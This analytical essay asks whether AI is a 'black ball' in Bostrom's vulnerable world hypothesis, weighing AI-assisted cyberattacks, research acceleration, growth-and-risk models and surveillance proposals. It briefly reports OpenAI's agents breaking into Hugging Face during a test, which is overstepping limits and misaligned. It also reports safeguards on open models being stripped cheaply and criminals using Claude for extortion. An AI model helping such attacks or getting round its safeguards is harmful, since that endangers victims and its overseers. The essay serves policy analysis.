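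The gap could change. AISI warns that its estimate is not a prediction of whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that set a record for open-weight models in July, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. Haigh nevertheless expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. A gap of 4 to 7 months from Astra's release in September 2026 would put this between January and April 2027.

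Open models can also be very cheap. A long attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable on that range, but an attacker with a small budget could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Defenders will get a new head start with each generation of closed models. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a head start of 4 to 7 months means defenders can use AI for tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as attackers can. This lead is useful only to organizations that can install patches continuously.

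### What small groups have done with AI

Criminals have already used less capable models in cyberattacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to extort money from them, with some demands exceeding $500,000. In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking person or small group with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attackers usually gave up on well-protected targets and moved on to easier ones.

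In both cases, one person used AI to do work that would previously have taken a team. The uplift was limited, however, since the attackers wanted money and ordinary security measures would have stopped much of what they did.

The number of attacks seems to have risen quickly since then. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says organizations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from people looking harder for signs of AI. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC found these attacks used no new flaws, and that AI had mainly made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. It also describes an apparently AI-assisted attack that disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that month. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers,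 so the case is weak evidence about what small groups can do.

AI companies' own agents have also attacked outside systems. In the most notable case, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. However, these incidents are closer to Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability than to Type-1.

### Could a cyberattack devastate civilization?

Small groups can already get AI that helps them attack computers, and many of them are willing to use it for profit. The argument that such AI is a black ball is weakest on how much destruction it could cause.

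NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, is usually described as the costliest cyberattack on record. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Halving world output, which is now over $110 trillion a year, would take about 5,500 attacks of that size every year, and Bostrom's threshold requires the fall to last more than a decade. The American and British governments blamed NotPetya on the Russian military, not a small private group. An attack by criminals on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, cost its owner about $3 billion in 2024.

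Cyberattacks have killed far fewer people than even Aum's worst-case plans would have. Hannah Neprash and her colleagues at the University of Minnesota estimated that attacks on American hospitals led to the deaths of 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The true total is higher because the study counted only Medicare patients, but it would have to be millions of times the estimate to approach 1.2 billion deaths.

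Past attacks may be a poor guide to the worst possible one, so analysts have also estimated the damage from hypothetical attacks. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes an attack that damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million Americans without electricity. It estimates the cost at $243 billion, which is less than 1% of a year's world output, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. In 2023 Lloyd's estimated that a major attack on the financial system could cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, or $16 trillion at worst, which is about 3% of world output over that period.

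Some estimates for a longer blackout are much higher. Peter Pry, who had worked for a US congressional commission on electromagnetic attack, told Congress in 2015 that a year-long nationwide blackout could kill up to nine in ten Americans. Many experts dispute this figure, and it was for an attack that physically destroys equipment. Even if it were right, about 300 million people would die, a quarter of Bostrom's threshold. To reach the threshold, attackers would have to cause similarly deadly blackouts in several large countries at once and stop all of them from recovering.

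The main reason to think that even the worst software attacks would do limited damage is that victims can recover. An attack usually leaves the machines intact, so people can restore data from backups or run equipment by hand. When attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, workers drove to the substations and switched the electricity back on manually within about six hours. Damage to hardware is more serious, because a large transformer can take two years or more to replace.

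AI could increase the damage a small group can do by removing the need for skilled labour. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and breaking into them all would take a great many human attackers, which gives the systems some protection. An AI agent that could break into each one for $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy, would need about $8.4 million for the whole country, less than Aum spent on biological weapons. The real cost could be very different, since a water system is nothing like AISI's simulated company and many attempts would fail. But in 2024 the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency found serious security flaws in 97 water systems serving about 27 million people.

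Even an attack on this scale would probably do most of its damage in the first days or weeks, because operators elsewhere would disconnect their equipment as soon as they heard about it. The attackers would also have to want people to go without water. Most criminals don't, because they need victims who can pay. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals.

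A cyberattack is therefore more likely to reach Bostrom's threshold indirectly, in the way Kallenborn and Ackerman describe. For example, it could lead a nuclear power to believe that an enemy was disabling its weapons to prepare for a first strike. Nearly all the deaths would then come from weapons that a small group could not have built.

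## AI as an accelerator of research, and whether it is worse than others

A small group of hackers could probably reach Bostrom's threshold only by triggering weapons that others had built. But AI might also help people invent new weapons, including some that a small group could build itself. In terms of Bostrom's urn, an AI system that does research draws balls faster, and one that anyone can consult makes each discovery available to more people. Universities and the internet also do both, and hardly anyone wants to shut them down, so those who think AI deserves more suspicion have to explain how it differs.

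### The catastrophic tools argument

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has set the worry out as three premises and a conclusion. They appear in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a 2024 wiki page whose main author is Katja Grace ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

1. There appear to be technologies other than AI that would endanger humanity if people developed them.
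2. AI will markedly speed up the development of such technologies.
3. AI will markedly widen access to them.
4. AI development therefore poses an existential risk.

Engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria make the first premise plausible. The second and third premises describe separate dangers. Faster research makes a dangerous technology arrive sooner, but it doesn't by itself change how many people can use it. Wider access lets more people use it, which raises the risk in Sotos's model.

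Even if all three premises are true, AI could still make humanity safer by speeding up protective technologies more than dangerous ones. AI Impacts lists a similar counterargument, that extra cognitive labour should also speed up work on reducing the risks. Its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* adds two more: developing a catastrophic technology may not make anyone likely to use it, and technologies destructive enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI.

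The history of nuclear weapons since 1945 supports the first of these replies, but only nine states have them, and the third premise is about what happens when many more people have access. The other reply is reasonable but concerns timing. A technology thirty years away at today's pace could arrive much sooner if AI speeds up the research.

The wiki page also describes a version of the argument about projects that most people would refuse to join. Large projects have always needed many workers, which has made it hard to organize anything as unpopular as mass murder. AI could do most of the work. If a plot needs 20 people, and each has an independent 10% chance of going to the police, the plot has a 12% chance of staying secret. If AI replaces 18 of them, the chance rises to 81%. AI Impacts objects that this version doesn't show how strong the effect is. The effect would be weaker for a group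 like Aum, whose workers were obedient and often didn't know what they were making.

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give one of the most detailed arguments that AI will speed up research enormously. They think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, starting soon after AI systems can collectively match human researchers.

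The calculation uses a standard economic model in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to *S*^0.75 × *A*^−2.4, where *S* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. The first exponent is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The second is negative because new ideas get harder to find. In this model, the 4% yearly growth in research effort over the past century produces technological growth of 1.25% a year.

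To make technology advance ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump about 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is roughly 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year to keep up the pace as ideas get harder to find. That is another 29-fold increase over ten years, for a total of about 620-fold. Human research can't grow that fast, but in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten millionfold in a decade.

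The case for a large speed-up is weakest on whether thinking can replace everything else research needs. If experiments take up half of a project's time, the project would only go twice as fast even if AI did all the thinking instantly. A tenfold speed-up would require cutting the total time by 90%. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by raising the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the increase they expect. They also argue that AI could design better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

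They add that progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not advance at all. This is a fair point about technology as a whole, but it matters less for the vulnerable world hypothesis, because a century of progress in mathematics would not amount to a century of progress toward making a new pathogen.

The dangers they expect from such rapid progress include engineered diseases and insect-sized armed drones. They calculate that one drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. They think a technology explosion would raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, but they do not claim that fast progress would be worse overall than ordinary progress.

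### Why an obedient AI might still be dangerous

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the danger would remain even if developers built AI that does what they intend and refuses to help with weapons. He assumes that people have already built artificial superintelligence (ASI).

People will want AI to understand the world as deeply as possible because this leads to new medicines and materials. But the same knowledge can reveal new weapons. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. A company can train its model to withhold dangerous knowledge, but armies and some open-source developers will set different limits. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. Nielsen cites work by Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could alter an open model to make it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

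Nielsen thinks this imbalance is permanent, because understanding reality is a clear goal, whereas restricting dangerous knowledge requires people to agree on what is too dangerous to share, and to keep agreeing as circumstances change. He therefore expects unrestricted systems always to be easier to build than restricted ones. He sees the basic problem as how much power AI gives people, whether or not anyone loses control of it. For example, an AI would be dangerous if it faithfully obeyed a member of Aum.

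He goes further, arguing that research on alignment, which aims to make AI act as people intend, may increase the danger by making AI easier to sell. His example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. ChatGPT's success then helped start a race between companies.

Nielsen is right that an obedient AI isn't necessarily safe. His claim that alignment research does more harm than good is much less certain, since it depends on how much the research speeds up AI, which he doesn't estimate. His argument about safeguards also depends on how quickly others can copy the best models. If only a few companies can afford to build the most capable systems, their safeguards protect people until others catch up.

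A sceptic might say that Nielsen's real worry is human ingenuity, not superintelligence. Nielsen fully agrees, but replies that AI could quickly uncover dangers that might otherwise have taken centuries to find, or that nobody would ever have found.

### The parity objection

That criticism leads to the most serious objection to the catastrophic tools argument. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a forum post by an AI researcher, argues that AI will speed up and spread all technologies, including the good ones. It adds that if humanity couldn't handle a new superweapon invented with AI, it probably couldn't handle one that people invented unaided. The post calls the catastrophic tools argument "fundamentally an argument against technological progress in general".

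Universities, the internet and economic growth also accelerate dangerous research, yet nobody calls them black balls. This makes it hard to dismiss the argument that AI isn't one either. Universities discover dangerous facts and train people to use them, including nearly all the scientists Esvelt worries about. The internet makes much of the same knowledge available to everyone, and in the 2025 laboratory trial, novices rated YouTube above any single AI model. Economic growth pays for laboratories, and gene-length DNA became far cheaper before ChatGPT was released.

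If speeding up discovery and spreading ability are enough to condemn AI, they are also enough to condemn education and economic growth, which have made people far healthier and richer. Anyone who makes the catastrophic tools argument must therefore either accept that conclusion or identify something that AI does and education and growth don't, and the argument's premises include no such difference.

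One reply is to accept the first half of the dilemma in a mild form. Bostrom's hypothesis is about technology in general and was not meant to single out AI. Governments can also restrict an accelerant at its most dangerous points without wanting to abolish it. They already control who may work with the deadliest pathogens, for example, without opposing universities. But this reply supports only similarly limited rules for AI, and stricter treatment would have to rest on real differences between AI and other accelerants.

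### Four ways AI might be worse

In a 2023 statement quoted by AI Impacts, Amodei warned that AI would "greatly widen the set of people who can wreak havoc". His 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, explains how a model could act like technical support, guiding an untrained person through a complicated process over weeks or months and helping to fix whatever went wrong. A university also turns novices into virologists, but this takes years, and their colleagues might notice that something is wrong. People can learn alone on the internet, but it mostly supplies information. Amodei fears that AI will supply the skill as well, with no colleagues to notice.

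If he is right, this would be a difference in kind. So far the evidence for it is stronger in computing than in biology.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything else. If the last century's technology had arrived in a decade, the Manhattan Project would have begun three months before Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the government would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

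Some institutions are slow because of their own rules. American regulators met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because they have to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. The internet also changed faster than institutions could adapt, but over decades. AI differs from it in degree, and the difference will be large only if the predicted acceleration happens. AI may also help institutions to work faster.

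*Unequal effects on attack and defence.* MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up reasoning and simulation much more than slow or expensive experiments. That could help an attacker who needs only a design, while defenders still have to test a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people. The attacker's advantage is clearer in software than in biology, because a biological attacker also needs experiments. A software attacker can test a program in minutes, while defenders have to get patches installed, which is the slowest step.

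It takes about a decade to train a virologist, who can then work in only one place at a time, whereas anyone who has a model's parameters can quickly copy them and run as many copies as their computers allow. Unlike a book, which is also easy to copy, a model may be able to work out why a particular experiment failed. A developer can't recall an open-weight model the way a university can expel a dangerous student. How much this matters depends on what the model can do, since even many copies of a model that gives poor advice would not be very dangerous.

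### Two ways it might be safer

A library lends the same textbook to everyone, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse some requests, ban users and search its records for signs of a plot, as Anthropic did in the cases it disclosed. The plotters who replaced 18 people with AI would have only two human accomplices to worry about, but they would also have revealed their activities to the company running the model.

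This advantage disappears once an open-weight model has the same abilities, which takes only a few months for cyberattacks. It is therefore a good reason to trust hosted models more than search engines, but it doesn't apply to AI in general.

AI also speeds up defence, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show. Universities and economic growth help defenders too, so this benefit alone doesn't make AI safer than they are. A hosted model is unusual because its developer can give it to defenders first, whereas a published paper reaches attackers and defenders on the same day.

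### How faster growth could lower the total risk

The comparison so far rests on the assumption that speeding up dangerous research is bad. But some economists think that speeding up technology as a whole could make a catastrophe less likely.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with the hazard rate, which is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe at a given moment. Adding it up over all future years gives the cumulative risk, *X*, and the chance that civilization never has such a catastrophe is *e*^−*X*. If the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, civilization has to pass through each dangerous level once, and faster progress shortens the time it spends there. Stopping is then the worst option, because civilization would stay at a dangerous level forever, and any constant yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe.

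Growth may also make people more willing to pay for safety. As they get richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and place more value on staying alive. The risk might therefore rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites some signs of a shift toward safety, including the rising share of spending on health and the sharp growth in research on alternative energy.

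Faster progress is less helpful if the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from living with them. For example, a virology experiment might leak a pathogen. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, *ζ*. Going through the same discoveries *k* times as fast then multiplies their cumulative risk by *k*^(*ζ* − 1), if policy stays the same. Doubling the speed halves the cumulative risk if *ζ* = 0, leaves it unchanged if *ζ* = 1, and doubles it if *ζ* = 2.

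### When people should stop

Stanford economist Charles Jones told the university's Institute for Economic Policy Research that AI could be more important than electricity or the internet but more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asks how long society should keep using such a technology.

In Jones's basic example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. People can stop using it at any time, after which they face no further risk and get no richer. They should continue as long as the growth rate exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Here, they should stop when that value reaches 10. Jones starts it at about 6, so they should continue at first.

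If doubling a person's income always adds the same amount of well-being, it takes 40 years for the value of a year of life to reach 10. By then people are about 55 times richer, but they have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefit of extra income falls somewhat faster, they should stop taking the risk after four or five years, when the total risk is about 4%. The best time to stop is therefore very sensitive to assumptions about the value of extra income.

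Jones agrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner that richer people should be more careful, but in his example being careful means stopping, which makes sense only if stopping is safe. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that if any dangerous technology already exists, stopping is not safe, and progress may bring a solution. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high.

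Stopping research would still leave some Type-1 vulnerabilities, because scientists can already make some dangerous viruses and would not forget how. But it would delay new dangers such as mirror bacteria, which pose no threat until someone builds them.

### Cases where speed helps and hurts

Suppose researchers will make 50 dangerous discoveries, at a normal pace of one a year. The table compares the total risk of catastrophe at this pace and at twice this pace, under different assumptions about where the risk comes from. The 0.5% figure is only an illustration.

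| Source of the risk | Normal pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.5% risk each year until the last discovery makes the world safe | 22% | 12% |
| A single 0.5% risk from each discovery | 22% | 22% |
| A 0.5% yearly risk from each discovery until it has a defence, with defenders also working twice as fast | 22% | 12% |
| The same, but defenders still complete only one defence a year | 22% | 96% |

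In the first row, speed helps because the dangerous period lasts 25 years instead of 50. In the second, speed doesn't change the eventual total risk but brings it forward, so the risk after 25 years is 22% at double pace, compared with 12% at the normal pace. Going slower would therefore benefit people who care mostly about the next 25 years, and it would give everyone more time to decide not to pursue some discoveries.

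The last two rows differ only in how fast the defenders work. If they keep up, each discovery is dangerous for half as long as before. If they can't, undefended dangers pile up, and the defence against the last discovery comes more than 25 years after it. The 96% is unrealistically high because people would notice the backlog and put more effort into defence, but it shows that acceleration is most dangerous when defenders can't keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a similar example, in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero.

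In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner list three conditions for their case for faster AI. AI must speed up technology in all fields. The danger must come mainly from the level of technology, or at least not grow much faster than the pace of discovery. And policymakers must choose the best balance between consumption and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that their result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI or whether to slow down particular fields.

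The long delay in replacing the American rules on DNA screening makes the third condition hard to believe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that a lack of coordination could prevent the shift towards safety, and that an AI whose values became fixed before anyone recognized a risk might never reduce that risk. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which covers an earlier version of the theory, also concedes that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous and research quickly becomes less productive.

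Two models from late 2026 add safety research, which takes time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of this research at the normal level cuts the hazard at every later stage of AI development by 64%. Delaying progress by a year would then lower the total risk, unless the extra year added more risk than the research removed. However, the 64% is an assumption rather than a measured effect of safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same productivity figure and sets it to fit a judgement about risk, in a scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe.

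### How much AI speeds up research today

AI has greatly sped up some steps in research. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that matching what AlphaFold did in one year would have taken 80 years and 300 billion hours of research by experiment. But they acknowledge that a predicted structure doesn't fully explain how a protein behaves. Knowing the structure is also only one step towards a drug or a weapon, and the other steps have not sped up as much.

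The effect of general-purpose models on whole projects is harder to measure. In early 2025 METR gave 16 experienced programmers a total of 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date. The trial is still a good reason not to rely on people's own impressions of how much AI helps them.

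AI companies have better access to these models than anyone else and a strong incentive to use them in their own research. So far none has reported a sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress, and even that would be far below the tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. But their forecast is for the decade after AI matches human researchers, and results on LabBench suggest that AI has not yet done so in biology.

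In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organizations adopt those products. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine.

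The slow diffusion of AI is a strong argument against expecting a century of economic change in a decade, but it is less reassuring about small groups. A criminal doesn't need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce and can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may take months to install a patch. If careful organizations adopt AI slowly and reckless people adopt it quickly, defenders could fall further behind.

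Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some people will misuse AI, but they doubt that training models to refuse is the best protection. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They would put most of the defences outside the model, for example in email filters. This fits the evidence from biology, where a DNA synthesis company can block an order without knowing whether AI helped to write it.

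### Which versions of the objection survive

The parity objection succeeds against the simplest form of the catastrophic tools argument. AI speeds up discovery and spreads ability, but universities and economic growth do too, so this does not show that AI is worse. Anyone who opposes AI on these grounds alone should also oppose most scientific progress. If AI sped up everything evenly, and institutions kept pace, it might even lower the total risk.

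No published laboratory trial has shown that AI helps novices much more than the internet does, which is a good reason to doubt that AI has already made biology uniquely dangerous.

The objection is much weaker against an open-weight model that can supply expert skill. People could use such a model anonymously to learn the work or have it done for them, and nobody could withdraw it. Universities also supply skill, but their staff get to know the students, and the internet, though anonymous, mostly supplies information. People can worry about anonymous, irrevocable access to expert skill without opposing progress in general, just as they can support universities and still want to control who handles smallpox.

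This combination already exists to some extent in computing, though the damage to date has been far below Bostrom's threshold. In biology, it depends on whether open models can teach practical laboratory skills. Repeating the 2025 trial with the best current open-weight models would be the most direct way to find out.

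## Proposals to make a vulnerable world safe

Whether AI is worse than other accelerants affects how strictly governments should regulate it. But a black ball could come from any field, so some people have looked for protection that would work against any technology. Bostrom's proposal is the most ambitious, because it would stop attackers by watching everybody. Other people want to develop defences before weapons, keep dangerous AI away from anyone likely to misuse it, or prepare before it spreads. These proposals would block different conditions of the Type-1 argument, and they vary widely in what people would have to give up.

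### Bostrom's four routes

Bostrom sees four possible ways to stabilize a vulnerable world:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that nobody wants to use a black ball.
3. Create extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Create effective global governance.

Bostrom expects little from the first two proposals. He rejects a general halt to invention, though not limits on a few dangerous lines of research. Changing people's motives would address the third condition, willingness. But if a single attacker can devastate civilization, the number of willing people has to fall to zero, and he can't think of anything short of re-engineering human nature that would achieve this.

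Secrecy, control of ingredients and the threat of punishment would not be enough against "easy nukes". Bostrom supports measures like these against particular dangers, but he doesn't think that together they provide a general solution.

That leaves policing and global governance. Policing blocks the fourth condition by stopping attackers before they act. Global governance is necessary because an attacker could work from whichever country has the weakest police. Bostrom says that if one release of a disease could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for any state to lack adequate controls, even one whose constitution protects privacy. A world government could impose these controls, but he thinks one superpower strong enough to impose them on everyone else would also be enough.

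### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the recording. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

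People may take off the tag only where there are enough other sensors, as in most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the ways people could use such a system.

Bostrom says that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. When he published this in 2019, the total for about 7.7 billion people would have been about $1.1 trillion, or roughly 1.2% of world GDP at market exchange rates and 0.8% after adjusting for price differences between countries. Today it would be about $1.15 trillion, or close to 1% at market rates. His figure is about right, and the world spends more than twice as much on its armed forces. But $140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate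 of its cost. It would also be a large share of income in the poorest countries, so richer ones would have to pay for much of the system.

Recognizing an attack in preparation is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The system would work best against an attack that takes a long time to prepare and looks unlike anything legal. Someone building a bomb at the kitchen table might be easy to spot, but a biologist altering a virus to make it deadlier would look much like a colleague working on a vaccine.

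### False alarms

When plotters are very rare, even an accurate system flags far more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, or one in a million, are planning an attack, and the system catches them all.

| Share of innocent people wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 100 |
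| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 1 |

Bostrom predicts that after attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To achieve even that ratio, the system could wrongly identify at most one in 10,000 innocent people as plotters, or one in 20,000 if it caught only half of the real ones.

These rates are for judging each person once. A system that judged everyone again every day, with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of error each time, would wrongly flag about 290 million people in a year. To keep the yearly rate at one in 10,000 people, it could make only about one error per 3.7 million judgements.

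The harm done by false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged. In the Panopticon, an officer would first question most of them. If the software wrongly flagged 8 million people a day and each took ten minutes to question, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could question them all. That would be intrusive but affordable. If the officers cleared nine in ten of the innocent people without releasing any plotters, they would also reduce an error rate of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. False alarms would do much more harm under another measure Bostrom mentions, locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city.

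Missed plotters could matter even more. The Panopticon would be least reliable against the most destructive weapons, which are also the strongest reason to build it. With a weapon that kills a million people, catching 80% of the 8,000 plotters would leave 1,600 attacks, more than enough to reach Bostrom's threshold. Catching 99.9% would leave eight. But if a single attack could kill billions, the system would need to stop all 8,000. To have a 99% chance of doing so, its probability of missing any given plotter could be no higher than about one in 800,000.

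### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues that it might be too late to introduce heavy surveillance after a black ball has appeared, which is when many people would first accept it. A leading laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it to kill millions. Governments might then have days or hours to respond, whereas the Panopticon would take years to build. International agreements are slow too. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that nuclear weapons might destroy them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

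He suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if nobody intends to switch the system on. Safeguards could include requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system and showing officials only the information their jobs require. He also argues that starting a careful project in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, because it could prevent a more reckless one in a crisis.

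The argument for building a surveillance system is strongest if a black ball is likely to arrive suddenly and surveillance could stop people from using it. Even then, a dictatorship could capture the system. If that would be as bad as the catastrophe, building the system makes sense only if it is more likely to prevent the catastrophe than to create the dictatorship. Nobody has a good estimate of either probability.

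Bostrom leaves open whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be good overall. He says that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people more conformist. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". He concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He recommends starting with partial measures, such as better oversight of biology laboratories.

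### Hanson's doubts about the trend

When Bostrom released a draft of his paper, the economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He noted that many people in technology think small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs, planes and computers, but said he had never seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had looked at a standard index of weapon lethality. Lethality rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the heavier weapons needed large teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do.

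This is a good objection to the claim that the danger has been growing steadily. It is weaker against Bostrom's argument, because a single discovery could make the world vulnerable without any earlier trend. The AI Security Institute's tests now show a clear trend in what AI can do in simulated cyberattacks, but they don't measure damage.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". He argues that some unlikely but terrible scenarios involve too little world government and others too much, and that it is very hard to weigh one kind against the other. He adds that existing institutions may handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the response to fears about nanotechnology.

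Bostrom wrote little about the disadvantages of strong governance because he considered them well known. Hanson replies that if thinking about the distant future can turn up new advantages, people should look just as hard for new disadvantages. He seems right. Bostrom's paper looks for reasons on one side, so a reader can accept everything in it and still not know whether a stronger world government would be good. Hanson's own priority is to improve how institutions work, so that people get more of the benefits of governance with fewer of the disadvantages.

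### Tabarrok on world government

Maxwell Tabarrok goes further in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, arguing that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. He says states caused the human-caused events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's.

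Tabarrok expects a world state to behave badly even if it wanted to prevent catastrophes. It could protect people only while it stayed in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent, blame unpopular groups for its failures, and suppress any invention that might create a rival. It would also want powerful weapons and AI for itself, and might end up seeking the catastrophic technologies that Bostrom calls "black balls". Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation is harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. Tabarrok suggests that at least that share of people might resent and resist a world state, so executing its opponents could be enough to reach the threshold.

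One reader replied that a state with such advanced AI would not need to execute dissenters, because they could not threaten it. This is not very comforting. Past dictatorships depended on soldiers and officials, and some fell when those people refused orders. A government that could watch everyone and police them with machines might never face such refusals. If such a government had a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the risk over a century would be about 39%.

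Tabarrok's historical comparison proves less than he suggests. States have killed more people than small groups partly because small groups lacked the means, and the question is what would happen if they had them. His point about motives is stronger. Bostrom says that effective global governance would make dangerous state weapons simple to deal with, because the governing body could ban them. Tabarrok replies that a government with the power to solve a problem may not use it. Most countries could stop subsidizing farming in wasteful and polluting ways, but they don't, because farmers lobby hard and the cost is spread thinly across everyone else.

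Other readers complained that Tabarrok treats Bostrom as recommending surveillance when he is mostly analysing it. Tabarrok accepted that he had been "a little sloppy", but pointed out that Bostrom does say civilization would need worldwide real-time surveillance to be generally safe from technologies that let individuals kill millions. The two men are closer on practical policy than on theory, since Tabarrok thinks moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies might do some good, and Bostrom would start with similar partial measures.

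### Can progress supply the antidotes?

Tabarrok favours fast and wide-ranging progress over a world state. He assumes that every black ball has at least one antidote in the urn, such as a cheap vaccine for an engineered disease, so faster progress shortens the wait for the antidote. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make much the same argument for economic growth. Tabarrok adds that if more people draw balls at once, the antidote is more likely to arrive before the danger or at the same time.

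That second effect is small unless people draw a large share of the urn at once. Suppose 100 inventions remain, including a black ball and its antidote, and they come out in random order. The chance that the black ball comes out before the antidote is 50% if people draw one invention at a time, 45% if they draw ten at a time, and 25% if they draw 50 at a time.

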